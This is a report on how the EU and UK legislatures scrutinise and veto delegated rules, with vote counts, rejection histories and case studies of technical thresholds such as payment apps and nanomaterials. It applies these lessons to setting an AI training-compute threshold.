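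Some parent laws also have an urgency procedure. *Chapter XI General Provisions*, part of one such law, lets a delegated act apply at once and remain in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. If either does, the Commission must repeal the act immediately. Companies could therefore spend weeks complying with a threshold that Parliament then cancels. Unlike the US Act, the clause does not treat the cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect.

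To revoke the whole power, either body needs the same majority as for objecting to a single act.

### The votes needed

Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720. In February 2022, when 353 votes were enough, it blocked an act on when fishing operators who had broken the rules could receive EU money. The vote was 368 to 297, with 33 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament objects to delegated regulation on European Maritime, Fisheries and Aquaculture* (2022). With 16 fewer votes in favour, the objection would have failed, however few members voted against it.

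To object to a delegated act, the Council needs a larger qualified majority than usual. Most laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Article 238 of the treaty raises the first figure to 72% when the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal, as is the case with an objection. Info Energy News' *EU Taxonomy* (2022), which reproduces a Commission statement, confirms that this majority applies to delegated acts. At least 20 of the 27 states must object, so any eight can block an objection, as can a smaller group with more than 35% of the population.

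The first taxonomy act shows how much the default outcome matters here. Genicot (2021) reports in *European Commission welcomes adoption of first delegated act on EU taxonomy* that about a dozen governments opposed it, including those of France, Finland, Sweden and several eastern states. It became law anyway. If the Commission had needed a qualified majority in favour, the same dozen might well have blocked it.

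Neither body can amend a delegated act, but Parliament can explain in its objection what it would accept. It did so in 2026 over a rule on biofuels. Since 2019 the EU had classed a crop as high-risk if more than 10% of its expansion took place on land that stores a lot of carbon, such as forest. Soy's share was 8%. The Commission then measured expansion from 2014 instead of 2008 and moved soy into the high-risk class, so soy-based biodiesel would have stopped counting towards renewable energy targets by 2030. Parliament objected by 388 votes to 248. According to the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use* (2026), Parliament complained that the World Trade Organization ruling behind the revision hadn't required the new starting year, and that the calculation ignored fields that produce two crops a year.

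The dispute was over the data the Commission compared with the 10% threshold, which never changed. Changing the data had the same effect on soy farmers as lowering the threshold. Parliament said it supported the parts of the act on palm oil and asked the Commission to keep them in a revised version, but it had to block them too because it could only accept or reject the whole act.

The Commission may try again after a veto. In April 2024 Parliament voted by 490 to 64 against changes to the EU's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024). The changes would have added Kenya and Namibia and removed five places, including Gibraltar and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the Commission adopted a longer list of changes that included all of these. Parliament rejected an objection by 431 votes to 218, according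 to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025). Under a strict American reissue bar, the repeated changes would at least have faced a lawsuit.

### How the choice of instrument creates or removes the veto

Parliament has no veto over an *implementing act*, the instrument that Article 291 provides for applying a law in the same way across the EU. Committees of member-state officials supervise these acts. In the usual procedure, a qualified majority of the committee can block the Commission's draft. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission can often adopt it.

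Parliament may still pass a resolution saying that the Commission has exceeded its powers or otherwise broken EU law. Under Parliament's rules of procedure, the resolution can ask the Commission to withdraw or amend the draft, or to propose a new law (European Parliament, 2025). The Commission may refuse. In July 2025 members voted 373 to 289 against an implementing act under the EU's deforestation law, but they could only call for its repeal (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on Commission to repeal its implementing act*, 2025).

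In 2026 Parliament voted 460 to 189 to object to the Commission's renewed authorisation of a genetically modified maize, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). The objection received 72 more votes than the one that stopped the biofuel delegated act. The maize authorisation, an implementing act that the Commission had already adopted, nevertheless stayed in force.

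Legislators therefore have reason to contest the choice of instrument when they write the parent law. As the Council of the EU explains, an implementing act cannot change the law that authorises it, so a figure of 10²⁵ printed in that law can change only through a delegated act or a new law. The choice is less clear if the law instead covers "models above a level of compute that the Commission shall specify". One lawyer could argue that the missing figure supplements the law, which calls for a delegated act, and another that it merely applies the law, which calls for an implementing act. Parliament could veto a delegated act but could only complain about an implementing act. Craig, in *Delegated and Implementing Acts*, calls the divide between the two articles "fragile".

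The Court has left the legislature much of the choice between delegated and implementing acts. In a 2014 case about fees for approving pesticides and disinfectants, the Commission argued that Parliament and the Council should have given it delegated powers. The Court held that they had discretion to choose implementing acts and that it would intervene only if they had made an obvious mistake. The choice therefore depends heavily on bargaining between Parliament and the Council each time they write a law.

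Governments tend to prefer implementing acts because their own officials sit on the committees. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, a report on the 2019–2024 term, describes repeated disputes in which the Council, and often the Commission, wanted implementing acts where Parliament thought the treaty called for delegated ones. Parliament won one such dispute, over the technical requirements for off-road machinery that also travels on public roads. When it lost, it often insisted on a narrower power, with more detail in the parent law. In other cases the two sides could agree on neither instrument and wrote the details into the law themselves. A threshold set this way has full legislative approval, but updating it requires another law.

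### How often Parliament and the Council object

Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, used records from Parliament and the Council and interviews with their officials to look for every attempt to stop one of the 545 delegated acts that the Commission submitted from December 2009 to April 2017. Members of Parliament tried to object to 33 acts. Sixteen attempts failed in committee, eleven failed in plenary and six succeeded. The Council objected to two acts, one about access to a secure satellite navigation service and the other about the format of data on research spending. The eight vetoes amount to about 1.5% of the acts.

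Kaeding and Stack also counted vetoes under the older procedure and found that Parliament stopped eight measures and the Council twelve between 2006 and 2016. The Council's higher count is a little surprising, since it could object only on the three limited grounds.

By its own count, the European Parliament stopped 16 delegated acts between December 2009 and July 2024. That is just under 1% of the 1,713 acts it received, of which 166 came in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next and 901 in the third. The plenary also rejected 15 proposed objections in the last of these terms. Parliament has since stopped at least one more act, the biofuel rule of 2026. The Council used its veto at least twice more in 2019, against an earlier money-laundering list and against rules on how vehicles exchange safety data by radio.

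Recent votes in Parliament have seldom been close:

| Vote | Subject of the delegated act | For objecting | Against | Abstained | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Fisheries fund | 368 | 297 | 33 | Stopped | Agence Europe |
| July 2022 | Gas and nuclear power in the taxonomy | 278 | 328 | 33 | Stood | HowTheyVote.eu |
| April 2024 | Definition of engineered nanomaterials in food | 388 | 188 | 47 | Stopped | HowTheyVote.eu |
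| April 2024 | Money-laundering list | 490 | 64 | 56 | Stopped | HowTheyVote.eu |
| November 2024 | Protection of dolphins | 123 | 511 | 41 | Stood | Agence Europe |
| 2025 | Money-laundering list, second attempt | 218 | 431 | 35 | Stood | HowTheyVote.eu |
| October 2025 | Low-carbon hydrogen | 180 | 373 | 20 | Stood | Agence Europe |
| 2026 | Soy in biofuels | 388 | 248 | 24 | Stopped | HowTheyVote.eu |
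| October 2026 | Certification of carbon farming | 199 | 407 | 45 | Stood | HowTheyVote.eu |

### Why vetoes are rare

All the objections in the table would have failed even under a simple majority rule, because more members voted against each one than for it. EU Law Live reports that the two responsible committees supported the gas and nuclear objection, but it still lost in plenary. The high majority requirement may, however, discourage members from trying to object in the first place. The 72% requirement probably matters more in the Council, where the dozen opponents of the first taxonomy act fell short of it.

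Kaeding stresses how much work an objection takes. Members usually have at most four months to understand a technical text, persuade a committee and assemble a majority, and they have few staff. They depend heavily on interest groups that have followed the subject for years. A company worried about a compute threshold would probably find a member willing to object more easily than the public would.

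A lack of time and staff can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2019–2024 term Parliament passed 50 resolutions against implementing acts, three times its total number of vetoes of delegated acts since 2009. Unlike vetoes, those resolutions don't need a majority of all members. Many also concerned genetically modified crops and repeated the same arguments, so they took little work to write.

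Kaeding expected the Council to object more often than Parliament because a few governments can organise more easily than hundreds of members of Parliament. The delegated acts showed no such pattern. This result is consistent with Kaeding's account, since a government mainly cares whether a rule harms its own country, and the Commission can avoid a Council objection by not offending too many governments at once.

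Kaeding and Stack think the Commission often gives way before a vote because it has less democratic legitimacy than Parliament or the Council and dislikes public defeats. Members can therefore extract changes by threatening an objection. They point out that American legislators also rarely used their simpler veto before the Supreme Court ended it in *Chadha*. Kaeding cites two cases under the older EU procedure, on animal testing and on seat belts for children in aircraft, in which committees dropped draft objections after the Commission promised changes in a later revision. Parliament's economic committee also sets aside time about once a month to discuss one or two delegated acts in public, which gives its members a chance to bargain before the deadline.

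Two cases are weak evidence of a general habit, and Kaeding admits that such influence is hard to observe. Vetoes would be rare if the Commission gave way early, but also if members weren't paying attention or if most delegated acts were uncontroversial. Parliament's formal declarations of early non-objection add little evidence. It made 36 on delegated acts in the 2019–2024 term, and it attributes many of them to crises and to the Commission adopting acts late.

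### Proposals for reform

Parliament has long wanted clearer rules on which instrument to use. In an earlier resolution, recorded by Parltrack, it asked the Commission to justify its choice each time and to explain why it regarded the delegated content as non-essential. The institutions agreed on criteria in 2019, but the criteria are not binding and disputes have continued. Parliament passed another resolution on the subject in March 2026, by 493 votes to 92. The European Parliament's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (2026) describes its requests that delegated and implementing acts be confined to technical matters and that members get enough time to examine them.

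The first of these requests would help little with a compute threshold, which is both technical and political. More time would help, particularly if a company disputes how the Commission counted operations and members need an independent opinion.

Forbidding the Commission to combine several delegated powers in one act would be more useful for thresholds. According to Parltrack, Parliament proposed this in a file on updating older laws, arguing that a combined act prevents members from giving an opinion on each power separately. If the Commission had to put a new compute threshold in a separate act, Parliament could reject it without losing unrelated rules. The proposal wouldn't necessarily have saved the palm-oil provisions in the biofuel act, since one power can cover several provisions.

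The European Commission says it will seek powers to make delegated and implementing acts only where "strictly necessary", and has asked Parliament and the Council to show the same restraint. This could make rules shorter and cheaper, but it could also leave more thresholds in parent laws, where they are harder to update.

The most ambitious proposal would end the distinction between delegated and implementing acts. *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* argues for merging Articles 290 and 291 into a single article, under which member states would deliberate with the Commission and both Parliament and the Council would have a veto. Their power to object to a threshold would then no longer depend on which type of act the drafters had chosen. The merger would require a treaty change ratified by every member state, including those whose governments now prefer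 implementing acts because Parliament cannot block them.

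## The United Kingdom: negative and affirmative procedures

Unlike the European Commission, which has no votes in the European Parliament or the Council, British ministers usually lead the majority party in the House of Commons and choose most of what it debates. They can therefore normally win the vote on a statutory instrument they have signed. No party has a majority in the unelected House of Lords, and peers can block an instrument even after the Commons has approved it, though they have almost never done so.

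The parent law determines which procedure applies to each power. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, a chapter of the standard guide to parliamentary practice, lists three tests that a committee of both Houses proposed in 1973: whether the power substantially affects an Act of Parliament, whether it can impose or raise a tax, and whether it is especially important for some other reason, such as allowing the creation of serious crimes. More significant powers should receive closer scrutiny, but drafters have not applied the tests uniformly. Many instruments are subject to no parliamentary procedure.

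### The negative procedure

In the usual form, the "made negative", the minister signs the instrument and then lays it before both Houses. It can take effect at once, but by convention ministers wait at least 21 days. Matthew England's count for the Hansard Society, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024), found 17 breaches of this convention among 291 instruments. Either House has 40 days to annul the instrument, not counting any break of more than four days. A member seeks annulment by tabling a "prayer", a motion asking the monarch to annul the instrument.

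If either House agrees to the prayer, the government must revoke the instrument. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 protects anything already done under the instrument and allows the minister to make a new one. The American rules are the opposite on both points. If a minister raised a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and the Commons annulled the increase five weeks later, anything a developer had done in the meantime in reliance on the higher figure would remain lawful, and the minister could lay the same increase again.

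After the 40 days, members can still propose that the government revoke the instrument. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, point out that nobody knows whether ministers would have to comply, because neither House has ever passed such a motion.

A rarer version, the "draft negative", requires the minister to lay a draft before Parliament and wait 40 days before signing it. Either House can block the draft by rejecting it in that time, but neither has to approve it.

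### The affirmative procedures

An instrument that needs approval before the minister signs it is a "draft affirmative". In the Commons, a committee of 16 to 18 MPs, effectively chosen by the party whips, usually debates the draft. The whole House then votes, normally without further debate. The Lords debate most drafts in Grand Committee, which meets outside the chamber and is open to all peers, and then vote in the chamber.

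Under the "made affirmative" procedure, used in urgent cases, a minister can impose a threshold for several weeks before Parliament votes, but the threshold lapses if Parliament does not approve it.

Some parent laws require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, and put every later use under the negative procedure. The House of Lords Constitution Committee objected to this arrangement in a bill on spaceflight because a later use could be as far-reaching as the first. Legislators would be tempted to use it for a compute threshold, since the figure needs frequent revision. Parliament would vote on the initial figure of 10²⁵, but an increase to 10²⁷ that exempted nearly the whole industry would stand unless somebody organised a veto.

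Strengthened procedures, often called "super-affirmative", let members comment before the text is final. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* describes the version for orders that remove regulatory burdens. The minister consults, then lays a draft with an explanation. For 60 days either House can pass resolutions on the draft and a committee of each House can make recommendations, which the minister must consider. The minister then proceeds with the original or lays a revised draft, and both Houses vote. If either committee recommends stopping the order, the order cannot proceed unless that committee's House overrules the recommendation.

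This procedure is the closest British members normally come to changing a number, because a committee can tell the minister which figure it would accept while the minister can still adopt it. But the procedure is slow, and the Law Society of Scotland told the Constitution Committee that such steps undermine the speed and flexibility that delegation is supposed to provide. The details also vary between parent laws. The Hansard Society once counted 16 variations in scrutiny procedures, and the Constitution Committee asked the government to stop creating more.

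England's count covers the 459 instruments that ministers and other bodies laid between November 2023 and 8 May 2024:

| Procedure | Instruments | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Made negative | 291 | Remains law |
| Draft affirmative | 136 | Never becomes law |
| Draft negative | 12 | Minister may sign it |
| Made affirmative | 7 | Lapses |
| Strengthened | 5 | Varies; usually never becomes law |
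| Laid for information only | 7 | Remains law |

The dashboard also gives a figure of 270 made negatives, but 291 fits the total better. Made negatives are a fairly stable proportion of all instruments. In *Living on a prayer (motion)*, Vangimalla and West (2022) counted 904 in the 2019–21 session, or 65% of all instruments laid.

Technical updates often follow the negative procedure. A 2023 act on the EU laws that Britain kept after Brexit, for example, lets ministers update those laws for changes in science or technology without an approval vote.

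### Why members cannot amend an instrument

Only a few parent laws, including those on the census and on civil emergencies, let members amend an instrument. The Hansard Society connects the general ban on amendments with the principle of delegation, under which Parliament has handed the drafting to ministers.

Witnesses also gave the Constitution Committee practical reasons against letting Parliament amend statutory instruments. David Lidington, speaking for the government, thought amendments would blur the line between making an act and making rules under it. Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Labour's leader in the Lords, expected members to repeat arguments they had lost on the parent act. A committee that scrutinises instruments feared that amendments would take up the time that delegation is meant to save. Lord Newby, the Liberal Democrat leader in the Lords, replied that without some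 power to amend "the whole thing is a pretty fair charade".

The time argument is weakest for a threshold, since one figure can be replaced without reopening the whole regulation. Lidington's objection is stronger, because a House that chose the figure would be taking back the decision it had delegated. Ministers can respond to criticism by withdrawing a draft and laying a better one. Of the 459 instruments in England's count, departments withdrew seven and laid six of them again. The Constitution Committee wanted ministers to withdraw and replace drafts more readily and to stop treating a defeat as a disaster.

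### Who decides whether the Commons votes

Ministers can leave a prayer undebated because government business has priority on most days in the Commons. In the 2019–21 session MPs tabled prayers against 13 of the 904 made negatives. They debated eight of the 13, but only three within the 40 days when their power to annul was undisputed.

The low number of prayers suggests that MPs were content to leave most instruments alone, or hadn't noticed them. But MPs who did ask for a debate couldn't rely on getting one. Fox and Fowler found that Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, tabled prayers against eleven instruments and got debates on seven, although governments had claimed that they always found time for the Leader of the Opposition's prayers. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, found that between December 2019 and March 2023 the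 Commons debated only one negative instrument that the Leader of the Opposition had not opposed. Fifty-two MPs from five parties signed a motion against an order blocking Scotland's gender recognition bill, but the 40 days passed without a debate.

Even when a negative instrument is debated, members may not get to vote on whether to reject it. If ministers send the instrument to a committee, the committee votes only on whether it has "considered" the instrument. Members who oppose the instrument have to vote that the committee has not considered it, and the result has no legal effect.

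Affirmative instruments always get a debate, but often a short one. Vangimalla and West found that in the 2019–21 session the median Commons debate lasted 20 minutes on affirmative instruments and 70 minutes on negative ones. Thirty-seven of the affirmative debates lasted ten minutes or less. Part of the difference arises because MPs debate a negative instrument only when somebody cares about it. The difference also suggests that requiring approval often makes MPs hold debates on instruments that interest none of them.

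### What the Lords can do and rarely does

Peers can get a debate more easily than MPs because the government doesn't control the Lords timetable. They can table a "fatal" motion, which annuls a negative instrument or refuses approval to an affirmative one. Unlike MPs, they can also table a "regret" motion, which records the House's criticism but lets the instrument become law. Peers who dislike a threshold but don't want to overrule an elected government generally choose a regret motion, which can still embarrass the minister.

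The Lords has more formal power over an instrument than over a bill. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can pass most bills without the Lords after a delay of about a year. Those acts don't apply to delegated legislation, so a successful fatal motion is final unless ministers lay a new instrument or pass a bill. Peers are reluctant to use such a strong power against an elected government, and by convention they reject instruments only in exceptional circumstances. But they have never given the power up, and in 1994 the House affirmed its "unfettered freedom" to vote on any delegated legislation.

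A dispute over income thresholds strained the convention most. In 2015 the government laid regulations lowering the income at which tax credits, a benefit for low-paid workers and families, began to shrink. According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2016), the measure was meant to save £4.4 billion and the Commons had already approved it. On 26 October peers voted to delay it until ministers had obtained an independent analysis and planned full transitional relief for those who would lose money. The government then abandoned the cuts.

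Ministers asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the peers' powers. Strathclyde (2015) concluded that the convention had been "stretched to breaking point" and proposed letting the Commons override the Lords' rejection of an instrument with a second vote. The Constitution Committee thought ministers had asked the wrong question, since the review treated a problem between Parliament and government as one between the two Houses. Lord Grocott said the government could have put the cuts in a short bill (Parallel Parliament, *Strathclyde Review Debate*, 2016). The government later shelved Strathclyde's proposal.

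Peers have since returned to restraint. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)*, a page of its procedure database, lists nine fatal motions that failed between December 2018 and July 2025. They covered subjects including probate fees, reductions in farm payments, and how large a stake foreign states may hold in British newspapers. A tenth, against regulations on protests that interfere with key national infrastructure, failed by 62 votes to 295 on 4 February 2026, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). The companion page, UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law approved (House of Lords)*, had no entries in spring 2026.

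### Every known rejection

The fullest official list of Commons rejections is in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates (*HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA*, 2002). Clerks of the two Houses compiled it and warned that it might be incomplete. The table adds four Commons rejections from Fox and Fowler, the later Lords rejections in the *Companion*, and the tax credits vote. The government counts that vote as a refusal of approval in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015).

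| Date | House | Instrument | Form of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Commons | Four negative instruments | Annulment |
| 11 November 1953 | Commons | Miscellaneous Control (Revocation) Order | Annulment |
| 26 November 1956 | Commons | Solicitors' Remuneration Order | Disallowance |
| 18 June 1968 | Lords | Southern Rhodesia (United Nations Sanctions) Order | Refusal of approval |
| 12 November 1969 | Commons | Four draft orders on parliamentary constituencies | Refusal of approval, on the government's motion |
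| 18 March 1970 | Commons | London Authorities (Transfer of Housing Estates, etc.) Order | Annulment |
| 30 June 1975 | Commons | Glenrothes new town development order | Annulment, on the government's motion |
| 5 November 1975 | Commons | Road Vehicles Lighting (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations | Annulment, on the government's motion |
| 25 February 1977 | Commons | Lothian and Strathclyde boundaries order | Annulment |
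| 24 July 1978 | Commons | Draft Dock Labour Scheme | Refusal of approval |
| 23 November 1978 | Commons | Draft order under the Children and Young Persons Act 1969 | Vote that ministers should not make it |
| 24 October 1979 | Commons | Paraffin (Maximum Retail Price) (Revocation) Order | Annulment |
| 24 July 1996 | Commons | Draft Central Railway Order | Refusal of approval |
| 22 February 2000 | Lords | Greater London Authority (Election Expenses) Order | Refusal of approval |
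| 22 February 2000 | Lords | Greater London Authority Elections Rules | Annulment |
| 28 March 2007 | Lords | Order on the location of casinos | Refusal of approval |
| 3 December 2012 | Lords | Order on the scope of legal aid | Refusal of approval |
| 26 October 2015 | Lords | Tax credits regulations | Delay, after which the government gave up |

That makes 18 rejections in the Commons and six in the Lords. The Hansard Society counts 16 rejections, eleven of them in the Commons, out of more than 169,000 instruments between 1950 and the end of 2014. The sources disagree about what to include. Fox and Fowler count only six annulments of made negatives by MPs, in 1951, 1953 and 1979, and leave out those the official list gives for 1970, 1975 and 1977. On either count the rate is around one in ten thousand, far below the roughly 1% of delegated acts that the European Parliament stops.

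Even the Commons figure overstates how often MPs have defeated a minister. The government asked them to reject six of the 18 instruments, and the solicitors' order fell in 1956 because nobody came forward to count the votes in its favour. The last made negative instrument that MPs annulled, in 1979, did concern a number. On an opposition motion, they overturned an order abolishing the maximum retail price of paraffin.

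### The scrutiny committees

Committees do most of the detailed checking, but they normally cannot veto an instrument. The Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reports on whether bills give ministers too much power or provide too weak a procedure for scrutinising its use. Its advice matters for thresholds because it comes while Parliament can still amend the bill.

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks the legality and drafting of instruments but not their policy. According to its April 2026 report, *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, the committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and drew Parliament's attention to 138. It cited defective drafting 49 times and doubts about whether the minister had the necessary power 21 times. Only one of the 138 was a draft affirmative. Departments routinely show such drafts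 to the committee's lawyers before laying them, so requiring approval may improve the drafting even when nobody opposes the instrument in debate.

The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy behind instruments, and the Commons has no equivalent committee. Its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), for instance, singled out three instruments, on community sentences, a database of private rented housing, and company mergers. If a minister laid an instrument changing a compute threshold, the committee could ask why the figure had changed and whom the change would exempt.

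A minister can also avoid scrutiny by using a power that requires no instrument. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* describes how the home secretary can change the way immigration rules apply without even telling Parliament. If an AI law let a regulator adjust its threshold through guidance of that kind, neither House would have an instrument to annul.

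Parliament has occasionally let committees influence the choice of procedure. Under the main Brexit act of 2018, a committee in each House could recommend turning a negative instrument into an affirmative one, but ministers could refuse. By mid-November of that year, the Lords committee had looked at 61 proposals and recommended the affirmative procedure for six. Ministers had accepted four of these recommendations and not yet answered the other two.

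### The case for reform

The Hansard Society wants to extend that sifting to all instruments. In Fowler's account, parent laws would no longer set the procedure. Instead, as each instrument arrived, a joint committee would decide whether it needed active approval. Permanent Commons committees, each covering a group of departments, would then question ministers on the important instruments, and MPs would vote on motions they could amend. Urgent instruments would have a faster route.

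This would suit a compute threshold fairly well. The drafters of a parent law cannot know whether a revision five years later will be routine or exempt most of the industry, but a committee looking at the actual figure could tell. Its members could also build up some knowledge of the subject, which a committee that meets once for a single instrument cannot do.

Ministers usually answer that the existing procedures are a sufficient safeguard. Defenders of the system add that Parliament chose to grant these powers when it passed the parent laws. Fowler replies that Parliament also passed the 1946 Act, which was supposed to let either House overturn a negative instrument, and that the government's control of the timetable has made that right largely unusable in the Commons. This reply is persuasive about prayers (motions to annul an instrument), though MPs would probably still lose most of the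 votes if debates were guaranteed.

In April 2026 the Lords procedure committee recommended making more time within the existing system by adding a Grand Committee session on Tuesdays, lasting up to three hours and reserved for delegated legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026).

### The definition of "serious disruption"

In 2023 the home secretary used regulations to set a legal threshold that the Lords had just refused to put in a bill. The Public Order Act 1986 lets the police impose conditions on a march or assembly, such as a different route, if they reasonably believe it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". That phrase works as a threshold, even though it isn't a number, because it determines which protests the police may restrict. A 2022 act allowed the home secretary to define the phrase by regulations, which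 both Houses had to approve.

The government first tried to define serious disruption in the Public Order Bill. Its amendments would have counted disruption as serious if it hindered people's daily activities, including journeys, in a way that was "more than minor". Peers voted the amendments down in February 2023. The Commons never voted on them because the government had proposed them only after the bill reached the Lords. Parliament did accept a similar test for new offences in the same bill, so its objection was to extending the test to the older police powers.

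In April the home secretary, Suella Braverman, laid draft regulations with much the same definition for those powers. Nothing in British procedure forbids this, but the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reported that it knew of no earlier case in which a minister had used an instrument to bring back something Parliament had so recently rejected in a bill.

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, proposed a fatal motion on 22 May, according to UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled Business items*. This was a strong candidate for an exception to the convention of restraint, if one exists, because peers would have been defending a decision they had made four months earlier. But the Labour front bench would not support the motion, and it failed on 13 June. Peers passed a Labour regret motion instead, and the regulations took effect two days later.

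Liberty, a civil liberties group, then challenged the regulations in court. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that Braverman had exceeded the power in the parent law. The power to define "serious disruption" did not extend to disruption that was only more than minor, because that is not what "serious" means in ordinary English. The court quashed the regulations but suspended its order during an appeal, so the police could keep using them. The Labour government elected that July continued the appeal, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the minister's power in May 2025, almost two years after peers had let the regulations through.

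The judges could intervene because the parent law contained the word "serious", and they could compare the minister's definition with it. They would have much less basis for intervening if a law simply told a minister to specify "an amount of training compute", because they could hardly say that 10²⁷ FLOP was outside the ordinary meaning of "an amount". If the law instead covered "the most advanced models", a developer or campaign group could at least argue that the minister had no power to set a threshold that caught dozens of ordinary models, or no models at all.

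## Five technical thresholds that came before a legislature

Counts of vetoes show how rarely legislators reject a rule, but they reveal little about how legislators treat a technical threshold once they consider it. Five such thresholds came to a vote in Washington, Strasbourg or London between 2014 and 2025. Four are numbers, and the fifth is a judgement about whether nitrous oxide is harmful enough to control.

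| Case | Expert or agency advice | Line put forward | What the legislature did | Line that applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment apps (US) | Agency analysts first proposed 5 million payments a year | 50 million | Cancelled it in May 2025 | None |
| Nanomaterials in food (EU) | The food safety authority suggested 10% of particles; national experts accepted 50% | 50% | Objected in 2014 and 2024 | The old definition, which has no percentage |
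| Diesel emissions (EU) | A committee of national experts approved the factors | 2.1 times the legal limit, then 1.5 | Failed to object in 2016 | 2.1, then 1.43, later 1.1 |
| Large online platforms (UK) | Ofcom advised 34 million users, or 7 million with resharing | The same | Approved it in 2025 | The same |
| Nitrous oxide (UK) | The advisory council opposed control | Class C drug | Approved it in 2023 | Class C |

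### Payment apps: 50 million transactions a year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, may examine "larger participants" in a consumer finance market. Congress left the agency to define "larger". In 2023 the agency set out to define it for payment apps such as Venmo and Apple Pay. Its rule let examiners check whether the companies obeyed laws that already applied to them, but created no new duties towards customers.

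No outside expert body advised on the number. The agency worked from confidential company data and state licensing records, and first proposed a threshold of five million payments a year. Many industry groups called that far too low, and one asked the agency to consider 50 million or 500 million. Banking and credit union associations, whose members compete with the apps, supported five million. Some consumer groups thought even that was too high, because it might miss companies that dominate money transfers to prisoners. The final rule, CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of a Market for General-Use Digital Consumer Payment Applications* (2024), raised the threshold tenfold. The agency published estimates for five possible lines:

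| Payments a year | Companies covered | Share of known payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 19 | 88% |
| 5 million (proposed) | 17 | 88% |
| 10 million | 14 | 87% |
| 50 million (adopted) | 7 | 98% |
| 500 million | 4 | 96% |

The share jumps at 50 million mainly because the CFPB had by then dropped one company from its market estimate, after finding that the rule might not apply to that company. A few companies handle nearly all the payments, so the choice between 50 million and 500 million affected only three of them. The CFPB rejected the higher figure because it wanted to supervise a mix of companies, not just the largest. It also rejected automatic increases tied to market growth, which it thought unnecessary and hard to administer.

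Republicans introduced resolutions of disapproval in February 2025. The Senate passed one by 51 votes to 47 on 5 March, and the House passed it by 219 to 211 on 9 April. President Trump signed it on 9 May, according to Bill Sponsor's list of actions (2025).

No one argued for a different number in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the Rule Submitted by the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2025). French Hill, who led for the Republicans, objected that the rule regulated companies for their size without evidence of harm and grouped together products with different risks. Mike Flood, the resolution's House sponsor, worried about small shops that use express checkout tools, and suggested that examiners might pressure social media companies over their speech policies. The Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, argued that federal and state regulators already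 covered many of these companies, according to his office's *Trump Signs Ricketts’ Consumer Payment CRA into Law* (2025).

Democrats responded by pointing to fraud. Maxine Waters said that complaints of fraud on payment apps had risen by more than 460% between 2018 and 2021. Hill replied that fewer than 1% of the complaints the agency receives concern this market. Both statements can be true, since a small number of complaints can grow very fast. Brad Sherman pointed out that Venmo held $7 billion of customers' money, although the rule would not have required Venmo to keep reserves. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals Rule That Would Have Subjected Large, Nonbank Digital Wallet* (2025) explains that the rule covered consumer protection, not financial soundness.

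Speakers in the debate made two factual mistakes, which were unlikely to change many votes. Waters said the rule would cover the 17 largest apps, but that was the estimate for an earlier threshold of five million, and the final rule covered seven. Hill objected to a 30-day comment period over the holidays at the end of an administration, but the agency had taken comments in late 2023, more than a year before Biden left office.

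The threshold had already lost its practical force. The agency's new leaders had set staff to "unwinding" the rule before either chamber voted, according to an internal email quoted in Bloomberg Government's *GOP Repeal of CFPB’s Big Tech Payments Rule Cleared for Trump* (2025). On 21 March the agency told a court that it would not enforce the rule for the time being, Payments Dive reported. Congress made the rollback permanent, because the bar on reissuing the rule also applies to later administrations.

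No general threshold for payment apps exists today. The agency can still order supervision of a single company if it has reasonable cause to think the company's conduct puts consumers at risk, and it can still enforce the law against any payment app. The resolution removed a predictable threshold but not the agency's discretion, which is an odd result for members who had complained of agency overreach.

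### Nanomaterials in food: 10% or 50%

EU law requires the word "nano" in brackets beside any ingredient that is an engineered nanomaterial, meaning a material with particles of up to about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre). A powder normally contains particles of many sizes, so somebody has to decide what share must be that small before the powder counts as nano.

Regulators count particles instead of weighing them. If half the particles in a powder are 50 nanometres across and half are 500, the powder is 50% nano by number but only about 0.1% by weight, because each larger particle has a thousand times the volume of a smaller one.

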